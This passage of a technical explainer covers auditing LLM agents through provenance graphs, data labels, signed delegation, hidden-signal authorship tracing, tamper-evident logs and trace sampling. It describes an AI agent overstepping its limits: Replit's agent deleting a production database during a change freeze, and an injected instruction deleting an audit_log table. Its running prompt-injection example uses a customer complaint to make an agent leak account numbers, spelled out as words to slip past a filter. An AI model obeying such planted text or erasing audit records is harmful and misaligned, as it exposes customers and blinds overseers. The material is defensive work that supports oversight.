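- It is *inferred* if it rests on an assumption, such as that each step used every earlier step.

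Even an observed link shows only that two steps had access to the same thing. In one set of customer-service runs, Zhao had to connect each important database change to every earlier database read, because the traces didn't show which read the agent relied on.

The assumption that each step used every earlier one is safe but uninformative. A run with $n$ steps then has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links, or 4,950 for a run of 100 steps. Any two runs of the same length have identical graphs, so the links reveal nothing about a run except how long it was. In Zhao's six collections of real runs, the typical run had between 0.1% and 1.8% as many observed links as this assumption would give.

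Zhao also tested whether the links help predict which runs fail. Each statistical model's score was the chance that it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where guessing scores 0.5. For coding runs from the SWE-Gym collection, a model using only simple counts, such as the number of steps and tool calls, scored 0.663. Adding four summaries of the links raised the score to 0.804. But when Zhao rewired the links at random, so that each step kept its number of links but pointed to different earlier steps, the score was 0.811. After correction for multiple tests, the real links didn't clearly beat the rewired ones in any of the six collections.

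This is a good reason to distrust a product that claims to spot risky runs from the shape of their graphs. It has much less bearing on the analyst's search, which follows particular links to particular texts. The rewiring also couldn't change two of Zhao's four summaries, which made a difference harder to detect.

The analyst can get stronger evidence by replaying the step. She runs the same model on the context from span 05, with and without the complaint, many times each because a model's answers vary. If the account numbers appear in 17 of 20 drafts with the complaint and in none of 20 without it, the complaint almost certainly caused the leak. If they appear about equally often, she should look for another cause. She needs the full text of the context, the model's settings and access to the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn. She should replay only the drafting,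 or use a test mail server, so that the investigation doesn't send more emails.

### Labels that follow the data

A provenance graph helps people trace a leak after it happens. The runtime can use much of the same information before the email goes out, by labelling data and passing the labels on to whatever the agent makes from it. This is information-flow tracking, an idea from computer security that Dorothy Denning formalised in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

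In the simplest version, the output of a step gets all the labels of its inputs. If a step uses the texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $L(x)$ is the set of labels on a text $x$, then

$$L(\text{output}) = L(x_1) \cup L(x_2) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n)$$

For the leaked email, the labels might be:

| Text | Labels |
|---|---|
| Employee's task | None |
| Customer records | Private to A, private to B, private to C |
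| Complaint | Written by an outsider |
| Draft 1 | Private to A, private to B, private to C, written by an outsider |
| Draft 2 | The same as draft 1 |

The company can then prohibit any email to customer A that is labeled "private to" anyone else. Under this rule, the runtime would have stopped both drafts. Spelling out the account numbers in words makes no difference, because the labels depend on what the model read, not what it wrote. The company could also show the labels on the approval screen. An employee who sees "may contain private data of customers B and C" has more reason to look closely than one who sees only a polite email about a parcel.

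The labels spread to everything the model writes. Even if the model had written only "Your parcel will arrive on Friday", the email would have had the same four labels and the runtime would have stopped it. A company whose agent reads several customers' records in most of its 1,000,000 runs would have to block most of its emails or ask people to approve them.

The easiest remedy is for the agent to read less data. If `read_customer_records` had returned only customer A's record, the model would have had no other account numbers to leak.

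A more ambitious approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns specific pieces of data, and ordinary software tracks where each piece came from. The labels can then be much more precise, because a delivery date from one document doesn't pick up the labels of every other text in the run. This works better for tasks the agent can plan in advance than for tasks where the next step depends on what a document says.

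Sometimes a person will have to remove a label, for example when customer B agrees to share an address with customer A. The runtime should record the removal as an action, along with who did it and why, because wrongly removing a label can also cause a leak.

### Where the links break

Some programs save time by handling several requests together. A mail tool might collect 50 emails, each from a different agent run, and pass them to the mail server in one operation. Sigelman and colleagues call this coalescing, which Dapper was known to handle poorly. A Dapper span belongs to a single trace, so only one of the 50 runs would appear responsible for the whole operation. An auditor checking any of the other 49 would find no record that its email reached the mail server. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans in other traces, so the mail tool can list all 50 runs if its developers add the links.

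When an agent works through a large file of customer cases overnight, giving the whole run one trace identifier puts every case in the same enormous tree. It would be better to start a new trace for each case.

Memory that outlasts a run is harder to trace. Suppose the agent had read customer C's complaint in October and saved a note to itself: "For late deliveries, list all affected accounts." In November it reads the note and leaks the account numbers. The November trace contains the note but not the complaint, which is only in the October trace. The analyst can connect the leak to the complaint only if the note is stored with the identifier of the run that wrote it and the texts that run had used. Labels should also stay with the note, or an outsider's instruction will look like the agent's own idea.

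This can happen without an attacker. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that store information shared by several users, where information meant for one user can affect what the agent does for another. They also scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and found an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to edit its long-term memory file. An ordinary trace might not distinguish this from any other file edit.

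Traces often break where a request passes from one company to another, sometimes deliberately. The W3C Trace Context standard allows a service to discard an incoming trace identifier and start a new one. If the service kept the old identifier, outsiders could use it to work out which requests belong together. An attacker could also forge identifiers to confuse the records, or set the sampled flag on every request so that the service records them all and runs up its tracing bill.

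A company and its supplier can still record each other's reference numbers for each request. If something goes wrong, they can match their records of that request without giving each other access to everything else. Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem how several organisations could reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the record.

### Recording who asked whom

When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, a shared trace identifier can show that the second agent's work followed from the first's, but not that the first agent had the authority to ask for it. Suppose the company's customer-mail agent asks the courier's agent to redirect a parcel, and the parcel goes to the wrong address. The courier says the company's agent requested the redirect, and the company says its agent had permission only to ask for delivery dates.

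Signed delegation is a way to settle such disputes. Whoever hands over a task writes down what the recipient may do and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. In this case there might be two such documents, or tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From | Employee 204 | Customer-mail agent |
| To | Customer-mail agent | Courier's agent |
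| Permission | Read the delivery's file, email its customers, ask for delivery dates | Ask for the delivery date of one parcel |
| Expires | 12 November 2026, 18:00 | 12 November 2026, 14:30 |
| Signed with | Employee 204's key | Customer-mail agent's key |

An auditor starts with the action and works back. She checks that the signatures are valid, that neither token had expired, that the recipient of token 1 is the sender of token 2, and that token 2 grants nothing that token 1 didn't. Finally, she checks whether the tokens permit the action. Neither token permits redirecting a parcel, so the courier's agent exceeded its authority, whatever the customer-mail agent asked it to do.

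*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends such tokens for work that crosses organisations. A token shows what the agent was allowed to do. The pointer in the paper's delegation field is still needed to show which request the agent was acting on, because one employee may give the same agent several tasks with similar permissions in one afternoon.

The tokens would not have stopped the leaked email, because employee 204 had given the agent permission to email the delivery's customers, and the recipient was one of them. The idea of listing the account numbers came from customer C. A delegation chain records only who gave the agent permission, so an investigator also needs the provenance graph to see where the idea came from.

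A chain also fits only actions that have one line of people and programs behind them. Three agents might each contribute a paragraph to an email, and the combination might cause a leak. For such cases, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the part of the network that contributed rather than a single chain. The company would still have to decide how to divide responsibility.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

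All of these links disappear when someone copies an agent's output into a report or a chat message, because the identifiers aren't copied with the text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the wording itself.

A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. Under this method, each agent has a secret key, which software uses to change the scores very slightly so that the agent is a little more likely to choose certain tokens. The favoured tokens change with the preceding words, so the pattern is hard to see without the key. In the researchers' tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, adding the pattern made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

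An auditor who holds all the keys can later check how well each stretch of text fits each agent. If $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_w$ measure how well each of $w$ tokens in a row fits one agent's key, that agent's score for the stretch is the average

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_w}{w}$$

The agent with the highest score is the likely author. Changes in which agent scores highest, and by how much, suggest where one agent stopped writing and another began.

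The researchers tested this on conversations among teams of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a tree or a star. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It beat the best alternative in every arrangement, but by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Existing methods of marking text, adapted to give each agent its own key, got 74.4% to 84.2%. A statistical method with no hidden signal, which compares each passage with typical text from each agent, got 72.9% to 76.6%. Two general-purpose language models working from the text alone got less than a third right, so comparing the new method only with them would overstate its advantage.

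A harder test was to identify the agent at fault from the transcript of a failed task. With the agents' names removed, three standard ways of using a language model to do this were right 0% to 4.2% of the time. When the researchers first used the hidden signal to restore the names, accuracy rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%. *Auditable Agents* reports these figures as "agent-level attribution", but they measure how often the three methods found the agent at fault, not the share of text traced to its author. The task is difficult even with complete records, since the same methods were right only 33% to 54% of the time on text with the signal when the names were intact.

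The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Without names in the transcripts, the approaches scored almost nothing, largely because they had no names to choose from. Picking at random from a list of four agents would be right 25% of the time.

The method can identify an agent's text only if that agent added its signal while writing. Adding the signal requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which companies that use a supplier's model often don't have. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against someone trying to remove or forge the signal.

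Suppose customer A pastes two paragraphs of the leaked email into a complaint to a regulator, and the company has lost its logs. If several of the company's agents help write emails, the hidden signal might show which one wrote the paragraph with the account numbers. But the regulator would also ask who approved the email and what that person saw on the screen, and the text doesn't contain that information.

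## Protecting, storing and disclosing the records

Even when a company still has its logs, a regulator may not believe them, because the company wrote them, stores them and might benefit from changing some of them. To convince an outsider, the company has to show that the agent couldn't influence the records and that nobody has changed them since they were written.

### The agent's account and the gateway's record

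An agent's explanation of what it did is easy to get, but it is more text from the same model, so whatever caused a mistake can affect the explanation too. If an instruction planted in a customer's complaint made the model list other customers' account numbers, the same complaint could also include an instruction not to mention this. The model also doesn't receive all the facts, such as who is on a mailing list it emailed.

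*Agent Flight Recorder* cites the July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes. An investigator would want to know which command ran, which check evaluated it and whether a person approved it. The runtime can record all of this as it happens. The agent can report the command it proposed, but it may have no information about the check or the approval.

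*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) treats the model as untrusted and has a separate gateway write the record. Software added to the agent's program intercepts each tool call and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and leaks, and applies the company's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

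While the gateway holds a call, the agent can't run other tools or call the model again. The reviewer sees the call's full arguments, including the whole draft of an email. Aegis waits five minutes for an answer, so employee 311, who took more than six, would have answered too late. The log should distinguish a timeout from a refusal, or an auditor may conclude that somebody rejected the email.

Aegis's median delay of 8.3 milliseconds comes from a local installation, so a gateway in another data centre would take longer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test, but its designers had built those attacks from known techniques. It also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At ten tool calls a run, the company's agent makes 10,000,000 calls a month, so the same rate would mean 120,000 false stops. However, all six were database queries that resembled a common attack because they contained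 an "or" condition, such as a search for parcels that are late or lost. A company could make an exception for its query tool, and its rate of false stops would depend mostly on how often its agent writes such queries.

Aegis would probably have missed the account numbers in draft 2, because the model wrote them as words. It would still have logged the draft in full, so the gateway's record can be useful even when its screening fails.

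Like the flight recorder, Aegis misses any email that the agent sends by another route. To prevent this, the company can keep the mail server's password in the gateway and have the gateway send every email, so that any other route fails. The company should also keep the log where the agent's tools can't reach it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a planted instruction makes an agent run a database command that reads the list of users and then deletes a table called `audit_log`.

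### A chain of four events

The gateway keeps the agent from editing the log, but not the company's own staff. A hash chain makes their edits detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so every entry depends on all the earlier ones. For the leaked email, a chain with shortened, invented hashes might be:

```
1  read_customer_records                    previous 0000   hash 7c1e
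2  send_email, draft 1: denied              previous 7c1e   hash a94b
3  approval of draft 2 by employee 311      previous a94b   hash 20f7
4  send_email, draft 2: sent                previous 20f7   hash d3c8
```

A manager might want to hide the block, because it shows that the company had a warning. If he changes "denied" to "allowed" in entry 2, the entry's hash changes from `a94b` to, say, `51d0`. Entry 3 still contains `a94b`, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes finds the mismatch.

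But a manager who can edit entry 2 can probably edit entries 3 and 4 too. He can then recalculate all the later hashes and produce a chain with no mismatch. At the speeds that *Agent Flight Recorder* reports, rebuilding a whole month of 10,000,000 events would take about eight minutes. The chain protects against tampering by the company only if someone outside it holds one of the later hashes. If the auditor received `d3c8` on the day of the email, the rebuilt chain will end in a different hash and reveal the edit.

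He could also delete entry 4. The remaining three entries would still form a valid chain, because nothing in it records how long it should be. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this weakness in a log with both chained hashes and signatures. Its test caught changes to an entry's time, tool or arguments, but not the removal of entries from the end. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that auditors can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it. That works only if the auditor has the latest hash or the number of entries from another source.

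Sending every hash to an outsider would be tedious, so companies can combine many events into one value with a Merkle tree. Software hashes the events' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left:

```
                     M = H(P, Q)
         P = H(7c1e, a94b)     Q = H(20f7, d3c8)
          7c1e      a94b        20f7      d3c8
         event 1   event 2     event 3   event 4
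```

Here $H$ is the hash function and $M$ is the root. To prove that the approval in event 3 is genuine, the company gives the auditor that entry together with `d3c8` and $P$. The auditor computes `20f7` from the entry, combines it with `d3c8` to get $Q$, and combines $P$ with $Q$ to get $M$. If the result matches the root the company published earlier, the entry hasn't changed since then. The auditor needs only two extra hashes and doesn't see the other events. A tree of 100 events would require at most seven hashes, and one of 10,000,000 at most 24.

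*Agent Flight Recorder* closes a tree after a fixed number of events, usually 100 in its tests, and calls each batch an epoch. It links each epoch to the one before:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

$M_t$ is the root of the tree for epoch $t$, the symbol $\parallel$ joins two values, and $R_t$ is the 32-byte value that the company publishes. If someone removes a whole epoch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records.

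Publication also prevents the company from showing different readers different versions of the log, one with the block and one without. Each version would be a valid chain, so no check of a single log could catch this, but only one version can match the published value.

The designers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and checked how often each layer detected it:

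| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain caught changes to every event except the last, which has no successor to reveal a change, so the 90% doesn't mean that tampering has a one-in-ten chance of success. The simulated edits left the later hashes unchanged, so the results for the chain and the tree don't cover a manager who rebuilds everything. Of the three protections, only the published root works against such a manager.

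The full scheme took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes these figures as added overhead, but its measurements show they are totals. The increase over a plain log entry is roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, and most of those bytes hold the eight fields. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to close the epoch and sign its root, which it could do in the background.

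Other measurements suggest that real systems are slower but still fast enough. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing an audit entry took 39 to 56 microseconds in memory and 6.3 milliseconds in a product that saves to a database. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports 2.7 milliseconds for the gateway's decision and the sealed record together. Relative figures can make these delays look worse than they are. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to an unprotected list, but that came to only 22 microseconds an event.

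The four levels of evidence integrity that Nian and colleagues define differ in what they prevent or reveal:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- At level 1, the storage accepts only additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- At level 2, hashes link the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it.
- At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

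Aegis is at level 3. The ranking is useful for comparing products, but it leaves out who controls the storage and the keys. A chained log on a disk the company can rewrite (level 2) may be weaker evidence than unlinked entries in add-only storage that another firm runs (level 1). A company that holds its own signing key can also sign a rewritten log. Publishing a root would expose the rewriting, but the scale has no level for it.

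The company can't make up for weak protection after an incident. Nian and colleagues note that a signature added later covers only the time since signing. If the company signs its November log on 1 December, an auditor can't tell from the signature whether someone edited the log in November.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Every way of storing or publishing a root requires the reader to trust someone, and both sides usually have to agree on who that is before a dispute.

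| Method | Whom or what the reader trusts | What both sides agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever administers the storage | That this administrator is acceptable |
| Signed root sent to the auditor | Whoever holds the signing key | Whose key counts |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and doesn't rewrite its history | Nothing about where to publish |

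Write-once storage prevents data from being changed or deleted for a set period. A timestamping authority signs a hash of the record together with the time, which proves that the record existed by then. A transparency log is a shared list whose operator can prove that entries have only been added, never changed or removed. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that identify websites. A public blockchain keeps such a list on many computers that no single organisation controls.

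*Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain but recommends it only for parties who haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. It considers a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggests that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be a better choice for partners with an agreed auditor. The paper implements only the blockchain design and compares it with the alternatives by reasoning.

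At the prices the paper assumes, publishing a root to the blockchain for every 100 events would cost the company about $230 a month on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and nearly $700,000 on Ethereum itself. An intruder could then rewrite only the events since the last published root, which cover at most about 26 seconds of the agent's activity. Publishing a root every 1,000 events would lower the cost on the cheap network to $23 a month but lengthen that period to about four minutes.

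Even with a blockchain, the reader has to learn from another source which account belongs to the company. The company could also delay publishing a root until it knows whether anything went wrong, so someone outside the company has to watch for late roots.

For the leaked email, a timestamp every few minutes would probably be enough. In the case of the redirected parcel, the company and the courier could send each other their roots every hour, as long as they started before the dispute. Neither could then rewrite its log without the other noticing, and they wouldn't need a third party.

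### Missing and false entries

A published root shows that the company hasn't changed what it recorded, but not that it recorded everything. The hashes will still match if an action bypasses the gateway or the recorder crashes for a minute.

The company needs a second source to find such gaps. *Mandato* (2026) plans a test that deliberately interrupts the recording system and counts how many of the calls that reached their destination were logged. Its target is 100%, and it treats any gap as a defect. It has no results yet, but a company can run a similar check every night by comparing the mail server's list of emails from the agent's account with the emails in the trail. The comparison is most convincing if different people run the mail server and the gateway.

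As another safeguard, the gateway can refuse any call it can't record. But then a recorder failure stops the agent's work. A company could apply this rule to emails, payments and access to private data, and let the agent look up public delivery times without a record.

*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the company was using the published version of the gateway and hadn't switched off the recording. The paper leaves this for future work and notes that stolen keys and actions outside the protected hardware would still be risks.

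An attacker who takes over the gateway at 14:00 can also add false entries, such as an invented approval at 14:01, with correct hashes and valid signatures. *Agent Flight Recorder* can't prevent this. It can protect only entries made before the attack, up to the last published root. *Proof of Execution* left forged gateway signatures out of its tests. An auditor who learns that an intruder had control from 14:00 should treat later entries as unverified and check them against other evidence, for example by asking employee 311 whether she approved the email.

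### Private data in the trail

Google's Dapper left out message content, although Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge that the content might have explained some slow responses. Engineers can usually manage without it because they mostly need to know which steps took the most time. Reviewers of the leaked email need the content as evidence, because a trail without it would show only the undisputed fact that the agent sent an email.

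An agent's full trail therefore contains a second copy of the customer data from 1,000,000 runs a month, collected in one place. If someone stole the trail, the damage could be much worse than that from the 100 leaks the company is trying to investigate.

#### Redaction

The company can replace sensitive details with placeholders before storing a text, but software has to recognise those details first. A redactor that looks for digits would miss the account numbers in draft 2, just as the outgoing-data check did. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and identifiers, to raw text.

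Redaction can also remove what the investigator needs. If every account number becomes `[ACCOUNT]`, she can't tell whether the email contained customer A's own number or someone else's. It is better to give each number its own consistent placeholder. If customer C's number is always `[ACCOUNT-17]`, she can see that it came from C's record and ended up in an email to A. But the company then has to keep and protect the table that connects placeholders to customers.

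A redacted copy of an email no longer matches the hash of the original. The company can either redact the email before hashing it and lose the original, or hash each part separately. Separate hashes allow it to show an auditor the recipient and time, and prove that they are genuine, while withholding the body.

#### Separate encrypted storage

*Agent Flight Recorder* puts the tool's name, the time and a hash of the content in the chain, and keeps the encrypted content in a separate store. An auditor can check the record for changes without reading any email. If she needs to read one, the company decrypts it and she checks it against the hash.

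Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the main trail holds hashes and redacted summaries that point to more restricted logs. They also suggest recording each export of evidence from the trail as a separate event. The company could then tell a customer which people had looked at their data.

The visible details, such as the time of an email and the tools the agent used, may still be enough to identify a customer who complained that afternoon. Short or predictable content is also easy to guess from its hash. A computer can hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers within a minute and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the content before hashing it and keep that value with the encrypted copy.

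If the company loses the content store, the hashes can't bring the content back. They prove only that some text existed.

#### A key for every event

An auditor investigating the leak needs to read four events, not the whole month. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with its own key, which it derives in two steps:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\text{master}, t) \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

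HKDF is a standard function for making new keys from an existing one. Anyone with the master secret can compute the key $K_t$ for epoch $t$, and anyone with $K_t$ can compute the key $k_{t,i}$ for event $i$ in that epoch. Nobody can feasibly recover $K_t$ from $k_{t,i}$, or the master secret from $K_t$. The company gives the auditor the four keys she needs, and these don't help her read anything else.

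This protects the other customers only while the company chooses what to disclose. If a court orders the company to hand over $K_t$, the recipient can read every event in that epoch. Because runs overlap at this company, 100 consecutive events could come from dozens of runs, most of them unrelated to the leak.

Deletion is awkward for the same reason. If customer C asks the company to erase his complaint, destroying that event's key won't work, because the company can derive the key again from $K_t$. It has to re-encrypt any other events it wants to keep from that epoch with new keys, then destroy $K_t$. A simpler design would give every event an independent random key, which the company could destroy individually. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 10,000,000 events would take up 320 megabytes a month, and the company would have to protect and back them up.

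Destroying a key leaves the chain intact, because the chain covers the hash of the content rather than the content itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't claim that destroying the key satisfies European data-protection law. It says that depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps the data, and whether the remaining details can still identify someone.

### How long the law says to keep it

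Article 12 of the EU's AI Act sets out, mostly in general terms, what high-risk systems must be able to log. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the user monitor it. The article lists specific fields, such as the times of use and the people who checked the results, only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention hash chains or signatures.

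Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that supply a high-risk system under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other law, particularly data-protection law, can override this requirement, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems, according to FireTail's *Article 12 and the logging mandate* (2026). A company that builds an agent for its own use may fall under both articles.

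FireTail, a security vendor, also argues that scheduled exports don't count as automatic logging. On that reading, a company that imports its approvals every night would not meet the requirement. Article 12 refers only to "automatic recording of events", so FireTail's reading may be stricter than the law requires.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles.

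The European Union's amending regulation changed who has to follow the three articles, but not their wording. A high-risk system in use before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that writes to customers about late parcels probably isn't.

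Data-protection law applies to the parcel agent regardless. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim or another law requires the company to keep it. The amended AI Act states that, apart from two articles, it doesn't affect the GDPR. White & Case notes that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI amendments took effect.

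The six months in the AI Act are therefore a minimum for logs, and don't entitle a company to keep every customer's emails indefinitely. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed audit records and the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible, but don't resolve it. One reasonable approach is to keep the content for a short period and the hashes, verdicts and policy versions for longer. A company that drops records sooner to save money still has to meet the six-month minimum.

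Automatic deletion also needs an exception for investigations. The EU's AI Office can now order a company to retain any data the office considers necessary for checking the compliance of AI systems it supervises. The company should be able to place a hold on a single run, so that it can keep deleting everyone else's data.

If the company destroys its content keys after six months and customer A complains in the seventh, an auditor can still confirm that the agent sent an email and that employee 311 approved its exact text. But the auditor can no longer read the text, so the complaint may be impossible to settle. Before choosing a retention period, the company should check how long customers usually take to complain after receiving an email.

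## How sampling loses rare failures

Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces. If an agent sends an email during a run outside the sample, the system doesn't keep the text, so an auditor can't read it later, however long the retention period is.

### Why Google kept one trace in 1,024

Recording a request slows it down. Sigelman and colleagues measured the effect on a web search cluster by changing the share of requests that Dapper traced:

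| Share traced | Change in latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.4% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.1% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% | −0.06% |

The experimental error for latency was 2.5%, so the last two rows show no measurable delay. A 16% slowdown is too much for a search engine, even if it makes debugging easier. The first production version of Dapper traced one request in 1,024 on average.

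Even then, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of traces a day, and Dapper had to discard some of them on the way to storage. It converted each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept a span only if its trace's number fell below a limit. Because all the spans in a trace shared an identifier, Dapper kept or dropped whole traces, even when their spans came from thousands of machines.

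Google could afford to discard so much because its services were so busy. If a notable pattern occurs once in such a service, Sigelman and colleagues argue, "it will surface thousands of times." To see when that is enough, suppose a failure occurs in $k$ runs and the system keeps each run with probability $s$. The chance of losing one of these runs is $1-s$ and the chance of losing all of them is $(1-s)^k$, so the chance of keeping at least one is

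$$1-(1-s)^k$$

At Dapper's rate of 1 in 1,024, this gives:

| Failing runs | Chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The company with 100 leaks a month, shown in the second row, would not have a single trace of a leak in about nine months out of ten. A service that handles 10,000 requests a second and fails on one in 10,000 reaches 5,000 failures in under an hour and a half. The company's agent, with the same failure rate, would take more than four years to reach that number.

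The table also gives only the chance of keeping the trace of at least one leak. If customer A complains, the auditor needs the trace of the specific email behind the complaint. The chance of having it is 1 in 1,024, no matter how many other emails leaked.

Dapper's designers knew that their premise failed for quiet services. They were introducing adaptive sampling, which targets a number of traces per unit of time instead of a fixed share of requests, so quiet services keep a larger share of their traces. They also wrote that a service with dozens of requests a second could handle tracing every one. The company's agent starts one run every two or three seconds, so it has no need to sample, even by Google's 2010 standards.

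The company might sample anyway because of a default setting. Jaeger, a widely used open-source tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of traces unless someone changes the rate, according to *The Benefit of Hindsight* by Zhang, Xie and colleagues. Dapper's rate is almost the same.

### Deciding before, after or in hindsight

Dapper uses head sampling, which means that it decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts. For the leaked email, this would work as follows:

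1. At 14:02:10, the runtime starts the run and draws a random number.
2. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, it sets the sampled flag to "no" and passes the flag along with the trace identifier.
3. The tools and the database read the flag and record nothing.

This takes few resources because most runs produce almost no trace data. But at 14:02:10 the runtime has only the employee's harmless request, and nothing in it suggests that this run is worth keeping.

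Tail sampling postpones the decision until the run is over:

1. Every program records its spans and sends them to a collector.
2. The collector holds the spans until the trace is probably complete. OpenTelemetry's collector waits 30 seconds by default.
3. It applies rules such as "keep every trace that contains an error, and 1% of the rest".
4. It stores the traces it has chosen and deletes the others.

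The company saves on storage but still pays to record and transmit everything. Zhang and colleagues estimate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1%. The default wait is also too short for agents. Before 14:03, the collector would have decided whether to keep the run with the leaked email, but employee 311 didn't approve the second draft until 14:08:57. A company should set the wait longer than its longest run.

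Zhang and colleagues proposed a third method, retroactive sampling, and built a system called Hindsight to test it. They compare the method to a dashcam that records continuously but saves footage only after a jolt.

1. Each machine writes all its spans to its own memory and sends them nowhere.
2. As a request moves between machines, each machine notes the address of the one before it.
3. If a program detects a symptom, such as an error, it sends out the trace identifier as a trigger.
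4. A coordinator follows the addresses from machine to machine and has each one send its part of the trace to storage.
5. If no trigger arrives, new data eventually overwrites the old. With the default gigabyte of memory, this takes about a minute on a busy system.

The researchers compared the methods on 93 services modelled on those of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, at up to 14,000 requests a second. They marked 1% of requests at random as the failures to capture. They tested two versions of tail sampling, one in which the program sends its spans in the background and one in which it pauses until the collector has received them.

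| Method | Failures captured as complete traces | Loss of peak throughput | Maximum trace traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Negligible | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, sending in the background | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, pausing to send | At best 47 a second, out of about 60 | 42% | 72 MB/s |
| Retroactive sampling | 99% to 100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

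When tail sampling ran in the background, the programs produced spans faster than the collector could take them in, so the programs dropped spans and left traces incomplete. At the highest load, this version captured fewer complete traces of failures than head sampling, even though it was meant to record everything.

The highest load in the test was about 36,000 times the rate at which the company's agent starts runs, so an ordinary collector could easily handle tail sampling for the agent.

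The test also made detection trivial. The researchers attached a label to each failure for the tail sampler to find, and had Hindsight fire a trigger for each one. Their results therefore show how well each method collects failures that a program has already detected.

### A leak that returns "success"

Zhang and colleagues limit their method to failures with symptoms that appear soon after the cause and that a program can detect. Hindsight's ready-made triggers detect errors, unusually slow requests and rare categories of request. Tail samplers use similar rules.

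A leaked email may have none of these symptoms. The mail server accepts the message, the tool returns "success" and the run takes no longer than usual. The run with customer A's email contains an error because the outgoing-data rule blocked the first draft. A sampler that keeps errors would have kept this trace, provided the runtime wrote a span for the blocked call. But if the model had written the account numbers as words in its first draft, the rule would probably have missed them and every span would have been marked successful.

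*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents recovered worst from tool failures that returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code. A trigger that fires only on an error code would miss those failures.

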